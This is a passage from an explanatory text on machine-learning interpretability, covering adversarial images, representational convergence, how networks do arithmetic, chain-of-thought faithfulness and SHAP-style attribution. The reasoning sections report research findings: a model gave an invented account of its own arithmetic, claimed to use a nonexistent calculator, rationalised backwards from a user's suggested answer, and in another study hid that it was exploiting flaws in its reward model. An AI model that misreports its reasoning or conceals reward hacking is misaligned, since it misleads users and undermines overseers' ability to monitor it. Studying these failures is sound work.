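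The participants might simply have matched colours, since bagels are golden too, so in a second experiment Zhou and Firestone had people choose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People tended to prefer the first choice for 71% of the patterns. In another version, participants chose from all 48 labels, and the network's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance. They did about as well when the experimenters did not mention a machine and asked only what the picture was.

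People could see these patterns, unlike the ones in the argument of Ilyas and colleagues. Zhou and Firestone came closer to that argument with 100 handwritten digits altered to fool a network. They asked people which digit the machine had mistaken each one for, and people did better than chance on 73% of them. But some alterations covered as much as 14% of the pixels, so the result provides little evidence about changes too faint to see. Earlier researchers had also found that people still read the altered digits correctly, so guessing the machine's mistake does not mean the participants were tempted to make it themselves.

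People may be worse at guessing a network's labels than they appear. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes the agreement between people and networks as weak and very uneven across people and pictures. When the experimenters controlled for factors such as the choice of pictures and the wrong answers on offer, agreement dropped to near chance. People seldom picked the network's label if the alternatives also shared an obvious property with the picture, such as its colour. The lower figures are probably the better guide to how well a safety inspector could anticipate a network's mistakes, because she would not have a short list of labels to choose from.

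Lu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI vision was still highly vulnerable to adversarial examples, although their own networks, which began their training on blurred pictures, resisted them better than the usual kind.

### Which one is the odd one out?

The experiments so far test for one difference at a time. Researchers can also measure representational alignment, which is how closely a network's whole arrangement of concepts resembles a person's. A common method is to show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. For a network, the experimenter calculates how similar the activations are for each pair of pictures, then takes the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. Random guessing would match a person's answer a third of the time.

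In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected answers to three kinds of question, each about three pictures. In the broad questions, the pictures came from very different categories. In the fine questions, they all came from the same category. In the boundary questions, people had to notice where one category ended and another began. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the one most people chose.

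| Kind of question | Standard networks | After training on human judgements | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Fine | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Boundary | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

Many of the standard networks matched people well at the boundaries between categories, which is close to what developers had trained some of them to do. They did much worse on the broad questions, and the weakest did hardly better than chance. One network put lizards near certain plants and fruits with similar colours, textures and backgrounds, instead of near other animals. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both language and pictures, did about as well as the better image networks, or slightly better.

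Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained the networks to be more like people. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so they fitted one network to an existing set of them and used it to produce a great many artificial judgements about other pictures. They trained the remaining networks on these. The lizards moved closer to the other animals, and on the broad questions the networks matched the majority answer more often than people matched one another. (This is possible because individuals often disagree with the majority.)

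The extra training also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. On the broad questions, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. This could matter more to a user than a few extra matching answers, because she could expect the network to have trouble with the cases she finds difficult herself. On the more ordinary task of learning new categories from a single example of each, the training improved the networks' performance in 32 of 40 comparisons.

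Models and people can agree closely on clear cases and still differ on others. *Shape vs. Context* (2026) took two similar-looking Japanese characters, "so" and "n", and gradually turned one into the other. Near the "n" end, almost everyone read "n". Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same general trend but never became as consistent as people. GPT-5.1 shifted back towards reading "so" where the character looked most like "n", which someone who had seen its earlier answers would be unlikely to predict.

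### Do networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that such differences should shrink as networks improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that networks' representations become more similar as the networks get larger, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. The proposed reason is that pictures and text both come from the same world, so networks that model either well enough should arrive at the same statistical description of that world.

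The evidence depends on how one measures the similarity between two networks. One method compares neighbours, for example by finding the ten pictures that each network represents as most similar to a photograph of a beagle and counting how many are on both lists. Another compares all the distances between pictures in one network with those in the other. A common measure of the second kind is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives 1 for a perfect match.

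Both kinds of score can be high by chance, particularly in large networks. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the data to measure chance scores and corrected for them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that most of the increase with network size then disappeared for CKA and other overall measures, but not for measures of neighbours. Larger networks were more alike in which pictures they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them or in the overall arrangement.

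Part of the similarity may come from the design of the networks rather than from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so training had made the models less alike. This seriously weakens the case for taking a high CKA as proof of a shared picture of reality, but it does not refute the agreement about neighbours, which is a different measure.

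That agreement falls sharply when researchers use a larger collection of pictures, and some have concluded that networks share only a coarse arrangement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute at least part of the fall to how agreement is measured. The ten pictures nearest to one of a beagle might show any kind of dog in a small collection, but in a huge one they might all show beagles in the same pose, so the networks have to agree about much finer distinctions to get the same score. Shi and colleagues think the rival positions differ largely because each relies on a different standard of similarity.

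A more basic objection is that similar arrangements can mean different things, just as maps of two different islands could show identical distances between towns. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on such grounds that similar internal structure is not enough to show that networks represent the same reality, and suggests that researchers study how networks use their representations in tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) is more sympathetic to the hypothesis, but says there is still no consensus on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

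Convergence among networks would help people understand them only if human representations converged with them too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats this as an open assumption, and argues that if brains share the representation, larger models should match brain activity better. Agreement among networks is not enough to show that people share their representations. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to both networks having learned the same non-robust features. If so, the networks share part of their representation, but people can't see that part.

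## How a deep network reaches an answer, and what it says about it

Knowing how a network represents its input is not enough to know how it computes an answer from that representation. Two people, for example, can add the same pair of numbers in different ways. Addition is a convenient case for studying a network's inference procedure because every reader already knows one procedure for it and can check the answers.

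To add 36 and 59 on paper, people write one number under the other and start from the right. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. Then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, and the answer is 95. Each step involves only two digits and perhaps a carry, so the procedure is easy. But the order matters, because the tens digit depends on whether the ones produce a carry.

### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds numbers by estimating the size of the answer and working out its last digit at the same time (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*).

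For 36 + 59, the first path approximates the sum. Some features respond to numbers of roughly the right size, others to a number near 36 combined with one near 60, and these activate a feature for sums near 92. The second path is exact but uses only the last digits. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer. The model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, as most people have, but it does not need to carry, because the rough estimate determines the tens digit.

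Lindsey and colleagues could not work this out from the units, because most of them are polysemantic. They trained a second network to imitate the layers of the first using 30 million features, few of which are active at any one time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, traced how the features affected one another, and grouped related ones by hand. This gave them a hypothesis about how the original model works, and they tested it by changing features in the original and observing its output.

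One of these tests used a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the volume's publication year, 1995, which the model predicted correctly. The feature for 6 and 9 was active too, although the text contained no addition problem. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

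### The explanation it gave

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the computation behind the 95 in that conversation, they found the same rough-size and last-digit features as before.

They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until it predicted the right numbers. Nothing in this process made the explanation match the procedure. Nisbett and Wilson suspected something similar of people, who often seem to explain their choices with a plausible theory.

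The model's explanation is a good argument that the answer is 95, because anyone can repeat the steps and confirm the result. But it is a poor guide to how the model will behave, because someone who believed it would expect the model to have trouble with carries. Many decisions also can't be checked independently. A loan applicant who receives a plausible reason for her refusal can't work out the correct decision herself, so she needs to know whether that reason affected the result.

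### Adding on a dial

People also add without carrying when they read a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the hour hand starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers, dividing by 12 and keeping the remainder. Addition modulo 10 keeps only the last digit of the sum.

On a dial with ten positions, each step is 36°. To add 5 and 7 modulo 10, turn the dial by 180° and then by 252°:

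180° + 252° = 432° = 360° + 72°

After one full turn, the dial points to 72°, which is position 2.

A network has no dial, but it can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. Two formulas from school trigonometry then combine the angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

The cosine and sine of 180° are −1 and 0, and those of 252° are about −0.31 and −0.95. The formulas give 0.31 and 0.95, which is the point at 72°. To find the answer, the network scores each digit by the cosine of the angle between that digit's position and this point. The digit 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.81, and 7, opposite 2 on the dial, scores −1.

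In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this procedure in a small network they had trained to add modulo 113. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, in which components called attention heads move information between positions in the input. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

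The network soon got all the training sums right and most of the others wrong, much like Thompson's chess table. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The change was less abrupt than it appeared from the test scores. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation procedure began to form after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before those scores improved, while the network still relied on memorised answers.

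The finished network used five dials, whose steps were 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. On a single dial, the 113 positions are only about 3° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. But numbers close together on one dial are usually far apart on others. If all five dials counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total, and the number one higher would score about −2.

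The developers didn't choose these five dials, and people probably wouldn't choose them either. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which dials it ends up with. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes, in describing earlier research, that different training settings can also produce a different mechanism. A person who knows the task and sees that every answer is correct still can't be sure which procedure a particular network uses.

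### Dials in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same procedure in three language models trained on ordinary text. They asked each model to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

All three models appeared to represent a number with four dials and a straight line. One dial makes a full turn every 2 numbers, and the others every 5, 10 and 100. The position on the line gives the number's size. A dial and the line together form a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. On the helix for the 10 dial, 46 is directly above 36, one full turn higher.

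Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this helix by changing the first number in a sum and then replacing the activations for that number. For example, they might change 36 + 59 to 20 + 59, then replace the activations for 20 with the helix for 36. If GPT-J uses the helix, the score for 95 should recover. At best, the helix restored on average about 86% as much of the original answer's score as the complete original activations did.

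They also worked out roughly where each step happens in GPT-J. Attention heads in the middle layers copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position in the text. The next few layers construct a helix for the sum, and the final layers convert the sum's helix into a number.

This resembles the procedure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since the dial for 10 gives the last digit, while the line and the dial for 100 give the size. It is still uncertain how well a single procedure describes these models. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite other researchers who think language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each held in particular units. They themselves think rotation may be only one of several methods that a model combines, especially in Llama, where the helix for the sum explained less than in the other two models.

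GPT-J's mistakes are some of the best evidence for the dials. Subhash Kantamneni reports in a post about the study that 45.7% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. For 36 + 59, the wrong answer 85 and the right answer 95 have the same positions on the dials for 2, 5 and 10, so GPT-J gives both high scores, and only the dial for 100 and the line can separate them. A teacher who saw a child write 85 would instead suspect a forgotten carry. GPT-J also tends to give smaller numbers higher scores, which would explain why its answers were more often too low than too high.

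*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 post from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI systems, reports that the same group of units in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B seems to handle sums such as 7 + 9, questions about what day falls two days after Friday, and questions about months. To find the month six months after August, Llama apparently converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this with the dials it uses for ordinary numbers, none of which makes a full turn every 12. Many people would instead count forward or picture the months in a circle of twelve.

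Individual units respond in very similar patterns across the different tasks, but this doesn't prove that the answer depends on them. To test this, Goodfire turned the dials for the sum while Llama was answering a question about months, and the month changed accordingly. But it had to make the dials' activations many times larger than they naturally are to get this effect. Goodfire itself calls the account compelling but incomplete. The experiment is good evidence that later layers can read a month from the dials, but it doesn't show how much those layers rely on the dials when the activations are left unaltered.

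### A carry that runs too far

The most useful explanation of a network's arithmetic so far comes from *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023), which studies a much smaller system, a one-layer transformer trained to add five-digit numbers. Its training data covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

The network has to write its answer from left to right, which is the wrong direction for carrying. In 44,444 + 55,556, for example, the first digit of the answer depends on the last column. The network gets round this by treating each digit of the answer as a separate problem. For a digit in the middle, it uses three attention heads, each of which looks at one column:

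- The first head adds the two digits in the column itself and ignores any carry.
- The second head checks whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, or to exactly 9.
- The third head checks whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.

A column that adds up to 9 creates no carry of its own but passes on any carry it receives, which is why the network needs the third column. In 45 + 55, the ones add up to 10 and the tens to 9. The network uses these sums to compute that a carry will reach the hundreds, and it correctly begins the answer with 1.

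Three columns are not enough for 445 + 555. To work out the thousands digit, the network checks the hundreds, which add up to 9, and then the tens, which also add up to 9. It doesn't check the ones column for this digit, so it misses the carry that starts there and puts 0 instead of 1.

Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and confirmed it by experiment. Ordinary testing could easily have missed it. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so two given neighbouring columns both add up to 9 in only one random sum in a hundred. A later paper puts the network's accuracy at about 99%, but the network can still get sums such as 77,778 + 22,222 wrong, because four columns in a row add up to 9.

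A person could predict these failures without doing any of the network's arithmetic. She would only need to know that the network uses digits up to two columns to the right, and then search a list of sums for carries that travel further. The developers at Hoogovens never gave the mill's operators a comparable description of the computer that controlled the rollers. But a person who already understands addition has an unusually clear idea of what can go wrong, and there may be no such simple description of a network that assesses loans.

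In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) found that a second layer allowed a network to avoid the problem. The larger network sorts the columns into those that certainly produce a carry, those that certainly don't, and those that might because they add up to 9. It then settles the uncertain ones from right to left before it writes the first digit. With extra training on rare cases, it got more than 99.999% of five-digit sums right. All 15 two-layer networks they trained on longer sums used the same basic procedure. Even with such a simple task, Quirke and colleagues had to discard two hypotheses about the procedure before they found one that worked.

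### How much remains unexplained

None of these studies accounts for a whole network, and they measure their success in different ways.

| Study | What it accounts for | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, small network | 95% of the variation in the scores for possible answers; 433 of the 512 units fit a formula for one dial well | The other 79 units |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | Formulas for 4,587 important units gave about 75% of the performance obtained with their real activations | How the layers combine two helices into one |
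| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Selected examples; the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried | Most of the computation, even in the successful examples |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B | Turning enlarged dials changes the answer | How much the dials matter at their natural size |
| Quirke and Barez, small network | Every pattern of right and wrong answers that they observed | How the network gets the first two digits of its answer; proof that it combines the three heads as they propose |

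These percentages don't measure how important the missing parts are. The 5% missing from the account of the small network hardly matters because it was mostly noise. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five dials from the network's output, its error fell by 70%. The account of GPT-J is missing the central step, adding the two numbers, which nobody has isolated. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the layers use the trigonometric formulas, but they could not find that calculation in the model.

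Quirke and Barez could predict an error despite the gaps in their account, because they had identified the part of the network that caused it. But a partial account does not rule out dangerous behavior in the unexplained part.

Researchers are still far from explaining most of what language models do. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network trained on one task. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) states that the company's developers don't understand how their models do most of the things they do.

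### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying only after it had answered. In a chain of thought, a language model instead works through a problem in writing before it answers. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the answer, just as a written carry helps a person with a long sum. Reasoning models are language models specially trained to solve problems this way.

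The model's written reasoning might still misrepresent how it got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The features they traced included a calculation of the square root of 64, which matched the written reasoning.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of calculation and concluded that the model had probably guessed, though they could not rule out some process their method missed.

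In the third example, the model got the same cosine problem, but the user claimed to have solved it by hand and suggested that the answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The features showed that the model worked backwards from 4, dividing it by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.) A reader would have seen a calculation that led step by step to 4, with no sign that the model had started from that answer.

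Lindsey and colleagues then changed the number that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning always ended at the user's answer. In the square root problem, the model always got 8 for the square root of 64, although its reasoning sometimes wavered. Anyone who already suspects that the suggestion matters can run this test without access to the model's activations. Detecting an influence that nobody has thought of is harder, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they knew what they were looking for.

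### How often a model mentions a hint

Researchers can use the same idea on a larger scale. They add a hint to exam questions, such as a remark that somebody favours answer D, and look for cases where the hint changes the model's answer. Then they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether three reasoning models and several ordinary language models described the influence of hints on their answers. When a hint had influenced its answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model. The other reasoning models also described such influence much more reliably than all the ordinary ones.

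With a rate of 59%, a reader cannot conclude much from reasoning that omits the hint. Suppose that the hint changes one answer in five, and that the reasoning never cites the hint as an influence when it had none. An omission is then 1/0.41, or about 2.4, times as likely if the hint had no effect as if it had one. This is 1.3 bits of evidence that the answer was independent of the hint, and it lowers the probability of an influence from 20% to 9%. For the ordinary model, an omission provides only 0.1 bits and lowers the probability from 20% to 19%.

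Both figures apply to a hint that the experimenters planted and knew how to look for. Chua and Evans note that they measured only one aspect of faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that its hints all encouraged the model to agree with somebody. A model that often mentions a professor's opinion might mention a leaked answer key less often.

Training may partly explain why ordinary models do so badly. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a program that scores its answers. An additional experiment by Chua and Evans suggested that this makes explanations less faithful. Reward models presumably favour reasoning that looks good, and an argument looks better than a statement that the answer came from a hint.

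Other researchers have tested the written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If none of these changes affects the answer, the model probably did not depend on the text. According to *Lie to Me*, the results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a model has no fixed degree of faithfulness that a developer could measure once.

*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Everything in the written reasoning may be true of the model's computation, yet the reasoning may omit the factor that mattered most, just as a loan officer may explain a decision accurately but leave out the influence of the applicant's accent.

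Reasoning models often produce a draft and then a separate answer for the user, who may not see the draft. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the draft may be the more faithful of the two, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two diverge in open-weight reasoning models. If this pattern is general, a developer who can read the draft has better information than the person the decision affects.

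### Concepts that reach the explanation

An explanation in words does not have to describe every step. A physician would be satisfied if the diagnosis a model named had led to its advice, even if she learned nothing about the arithmetic. Researchers can sometimes check this by looking for the concept of that diagnosis inside the model, suppressing it, and seeing whether the advice changes.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, nausea, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which other symptom to check for. The model's answer was disturbed vision, with the explanation that the patient's condition strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description had not mentioned preeclampsia, but the model's features for it were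 already active when it selected this symptom.

When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder disorder. So the diagnosis in the explanation had influenced the advice. The explanation was faithful on the point a physician would probably care about most, even though the model cannot describe how it adds two numbers.

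This was a textbook case. The result was less clear for a 45-year-old man who had swollen ankles and was increasingly short of breath. The model recommended asking about chest pain and sensibly explained that it could be a sign of an acute heart condition. The features for that condition were active, but the patient's listed symptoms contributed only weakly to them. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another or had mentioned chest pain for some other reason.

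Training can also keep an active concept out of a model's explanations. In an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues followed up, researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score its answers, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers also penalised the model for mentioning these flaws, so it did not reveal them when asked about its behaviour.

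Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of 100 cases when they presented the same text without the conversation format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability of the model starting an unrequested extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. The concept was therefore affecting the poems, but a user who asked the model to explain the extra verse would not have learned this.

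## Explaining a single decision

Someone who asks why a program turned her down may get a table that puts a number next to each fact about her. This is an additive explanation, which describes one decision as a sum of contributions, one from each feature. If a naive Bayes classifier made the decision, the table shows the computation itself, because the classifier only added those numbers to the prior. A table for a deep network can look the same, but it is a summary that another program made by observing how the network's output changes.

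*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) shows both kinds of table for a passenger on the Titanic, an adult woman in third class. Naive Bayes gave her a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. In bits, the prior is −1.1 and the final total is +1.0, so the three facts contributed about 2.1 bits. Only her sex raised her chance, while her class lowered it and her age lowered it slightly. A neural network gave her a lower chance, and its table had a much larger negative number for third class. A reader could compare the two tables line by line, but the network did not compute its prediction by adding the numbers in its table.

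Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They think explaining a complex model requires a simpler model that approximates it. What a person learns from the simpler model then depends on how its designers chose to approximate the complex one.

### Saliency maps and LIME

The heatmaps that exposed the captions on the horse photographs are examples of saliency maps. The simplest kind shows how much the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Such a map can miss evidence the network relies on. Suppose a classifier starts at even odds and finds 10 bits of evidence for "cat", which raises the probability to 99.9%. Removing all that evidence would return the probability to 50%, but slightly weakening any one piece hardly changes it, so the map would be almost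 blank.

Other methods compare the picture with a reference input. In DeepLIFT, the user chooses a typical, uninformative input, and the contributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero, according to Lundberg and Lee. The choice of reference affects the result. For example, if the reference is all black, the black pixels in a cat's fur contribute nothing, because they are the same in both pictures.

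*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works for any classifier because it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. To explain why a program classified an email as spam, LIME makes many copies of the email with different words missing and runs the program on each one. It then finds a weighted sum of the words that approximates the program's outputs, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. It also favours sums with few words, so that people can read them. For a photograph, LIME removes patches by replacing them with the average of the neighbouring pixels.

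Explaining a single decision can expose a classifier that is right for a bad reason. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) describes a program that sorted online messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the program depended on a quirk of that collection of messages and could not have told such messages apart in the real world. People needed only a rough idea of which words mattered to discover this.

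The size of each contribution is less reliable. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers used rules of thumb to decide how much weight to give each copy and how strongly to favour short sums. As a result, the contributions may not add up to the output they are supposed to explain.

### From Kononenko's sums to SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to give every classifier the kind of explanation that naive Bayes already has. Kononenko had tried this in 2008 with Marko Robnik-Šikonja, using a method that hid one feature at a time and measured how much the output changed on average.

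Štrumbelj and Kononenko show why hiding one feature at a time fails to measure each feature's contribution. Suppose a program outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present, and both are. If the first is hidden, the output is still certain to be 1, because the second is enough alone. The same is true if the second is hidden instead, so both features get a contribution of zero and neither seems to have caused the output.

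They solved this with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the gains of a group among its members. The method reveals the features one by one:

1. Start with the baseline, the average output when nobody knows any of the features.
2. Reveal the features in some order, and record how much the average output changes each time.
3. Do this for every possible order, and average the changes for each feature.

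For feature *i*, this gives

contribution of *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(earlier features and *i*) − *v*(earlier features)]

where *v* is the average output once the features in brackets are known. In the example, three of the four combinations give an output of 1, so the baseline is 0.75. Whichever feature comes first raises the average to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each contributes 0.125, and together they account for the whole rise of 0.25.

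Shapley proved that only this rule meets four requirements. The contributions must add up to the total change, interchangeable features must get equal contributions, and a feature that never makes a difference must get zero. If two games are combined into one, each player's share must equal the sum of its shares in the two games.

Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the averages from random samples. In the worst case, they need about 65,000 samples per feature to get 99% of the contributions within 0.01 of the exact values. For one set of medical records with 279 features, explaining a single prediction could take more than an hour. They doubt that people could understand an explanation with a hundred or more features anyway. They report that oncologists found the tables very useful, but don't say how many they asked.

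*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended this method, and Lundberg and Lee developed the idea into SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, all produce sums of the same form. Only Shapley values meet three requirements for such sums:

- The contributions and the baseline add up to the model's output.
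- A feature that is missing from the input contributes nothing.
- If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution does not fall.

They also worked out how much importance LIME would have to give each altered copy in order to produce Shapley values.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this proof leaves someone to decide what the model's output is when only some features are known. Suppose a filter outputs 1 if an email contains the word "Hong" and 0 otherwise. Half of all emails contain both "Hong" and "Kong", and the rest contain neither. For an email with both words, if the method fills in each unknown word independently, "Hong" contributes 0.5 and "Kong" contributes 0. If it takes account of how the words occur together, each contributes 0.25, because an email that contains "Kong" must also contain "Hong".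 Both answers satisfy the three requirements. A loan applicant who asks whether the bank's program used her postcode could therefore be told yes or no, depending on a choice that does not appear in the table.

SHAP measures each weight against its average, so even for a naive Bayes classifier, its values differ from those in the evidence table. Suppose that a word adds 2 bits when present and subtracts 1 bit when absent, and that half of all emails contain it. The average is +0.5 bits, so if the features are independent, SHAP gives the word +1.5 bits when it is present. The other 0.5 bits are in the baseline, so the total is still correct, but a person who checks the 1.5 against the classifier's table will find 2 instead.

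### When each contribution is correct but the table misleads

Suppose a hospital program checks prescriptions for two drugs that patients must take together. It outputs 1, a warning, if a prescription contains exactly one of them, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the baseline, which is the program's average output, is 0.5.

A patient's prescription contains both drugs, so the output is 0. Finding the Shapley values involves revealing the drugs one at a time. After the first is revealed, the second may or may not be present, so the average output stays at 0.5. Revealing the second lowers it to 0. Each drug therefore contributes 0 when revealed first and −0.5 when revealed second, an average of −0.25.

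Leaving out either drug sets off the warning, but a physician might conclude from this table that each drug makes a warning a little less likely and that leaving one out would make little difference.

| Drugs on the prescription | Program's output | Baseline plus the contributions of the drugs present |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Only one | 1 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

The values correctly measure how much someone learns from finding out that a drug is on the prescription, but the physician wants to know what would happen if she took it off.

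The method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko does calculate the missing information. It finds that neither drug has any effect by itself and that the pair has an effect of −0.5. It then divides the −0.5 equally between the drugs and shows the physician only the result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko planned to show the most important combinations in future work, which would help. LIME does no better. If it gives all four prescriptions equal importance, the best-fitting sum gives each drug a contribution of 0 and every prescription an output of 0.5.

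A naive Bayes table cannot mislead in this way, but naive Bayes also could not have learned the rule about the two drugs, because that rule is an XOR function.

### Sufficient reasons

An explanation can also list the facts that settled a decision without giving a number for each. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. Smaller sets are usually more useful.

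Suppose a bank uses naive Bayes and an applicant's record totals +6 bits for refusal. A feature's swing is the amount the total would fall if that feature took the value most favourable to her. The swings are 5 bits for an unpaid bill, 4 for a high credit card balance, 2 for a new job and 1 for a recent move.

Together, the unpaid bill and the card balance are a sufficient reason for the refusal. Even if the other two facts were as favourable as possible, the total would fall only to 6 − 2 − 1 = +3. No single fact is sufficient. With only the unpaid bill fixed, for example, the other three could lower the total to 6 − 4 − 2 − 1 = −1.

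Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) prove in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that this procedure always finds a smallest possible sufficient reason. The computer sorts the features by swing, then takes them from the largest down until the rest can no longer change the decision. This takes little more time than sorting the list, while earlier methods could take exponentially long.

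The bank's refusal has other sufficient reasons too. The unpaid bill and the new job are enough, because the total would be at least +1 whatever the other two facts were. The card balance, the new job and the recent move are also enough together, even without the unpaid bill. If the bank mentions only the bill and the card balance, the applicant may pay the bill and be surprised when the bank refuses her again, with a total of +1. Since all of these reasons are true, the bank can give whichever one suits it.

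Real records can have far more sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 datasets and found an average of about 29,000 per decision, even though they stopped counting at a million and left out any reason that still worked with a feature removed. When they used these lists to check SHAP on two datasets, the five features with the largest SHAP values usually overlapped with the five that appeared in the most reasons, but sometimes there was no overlap.

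### Why the same questions are harder for networks

A sufficient reason for a decision can be much harder to find for a network than for a linear model, which adds up weighted features. In a linear model, the value of a feature that counts most against the decision is the same whatever the other features are, so the computer has to check only one worst case. In a network, that value can depend on all the other features. If 100 yes-or-no features are left open, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and there may be no shortcut for checking them.

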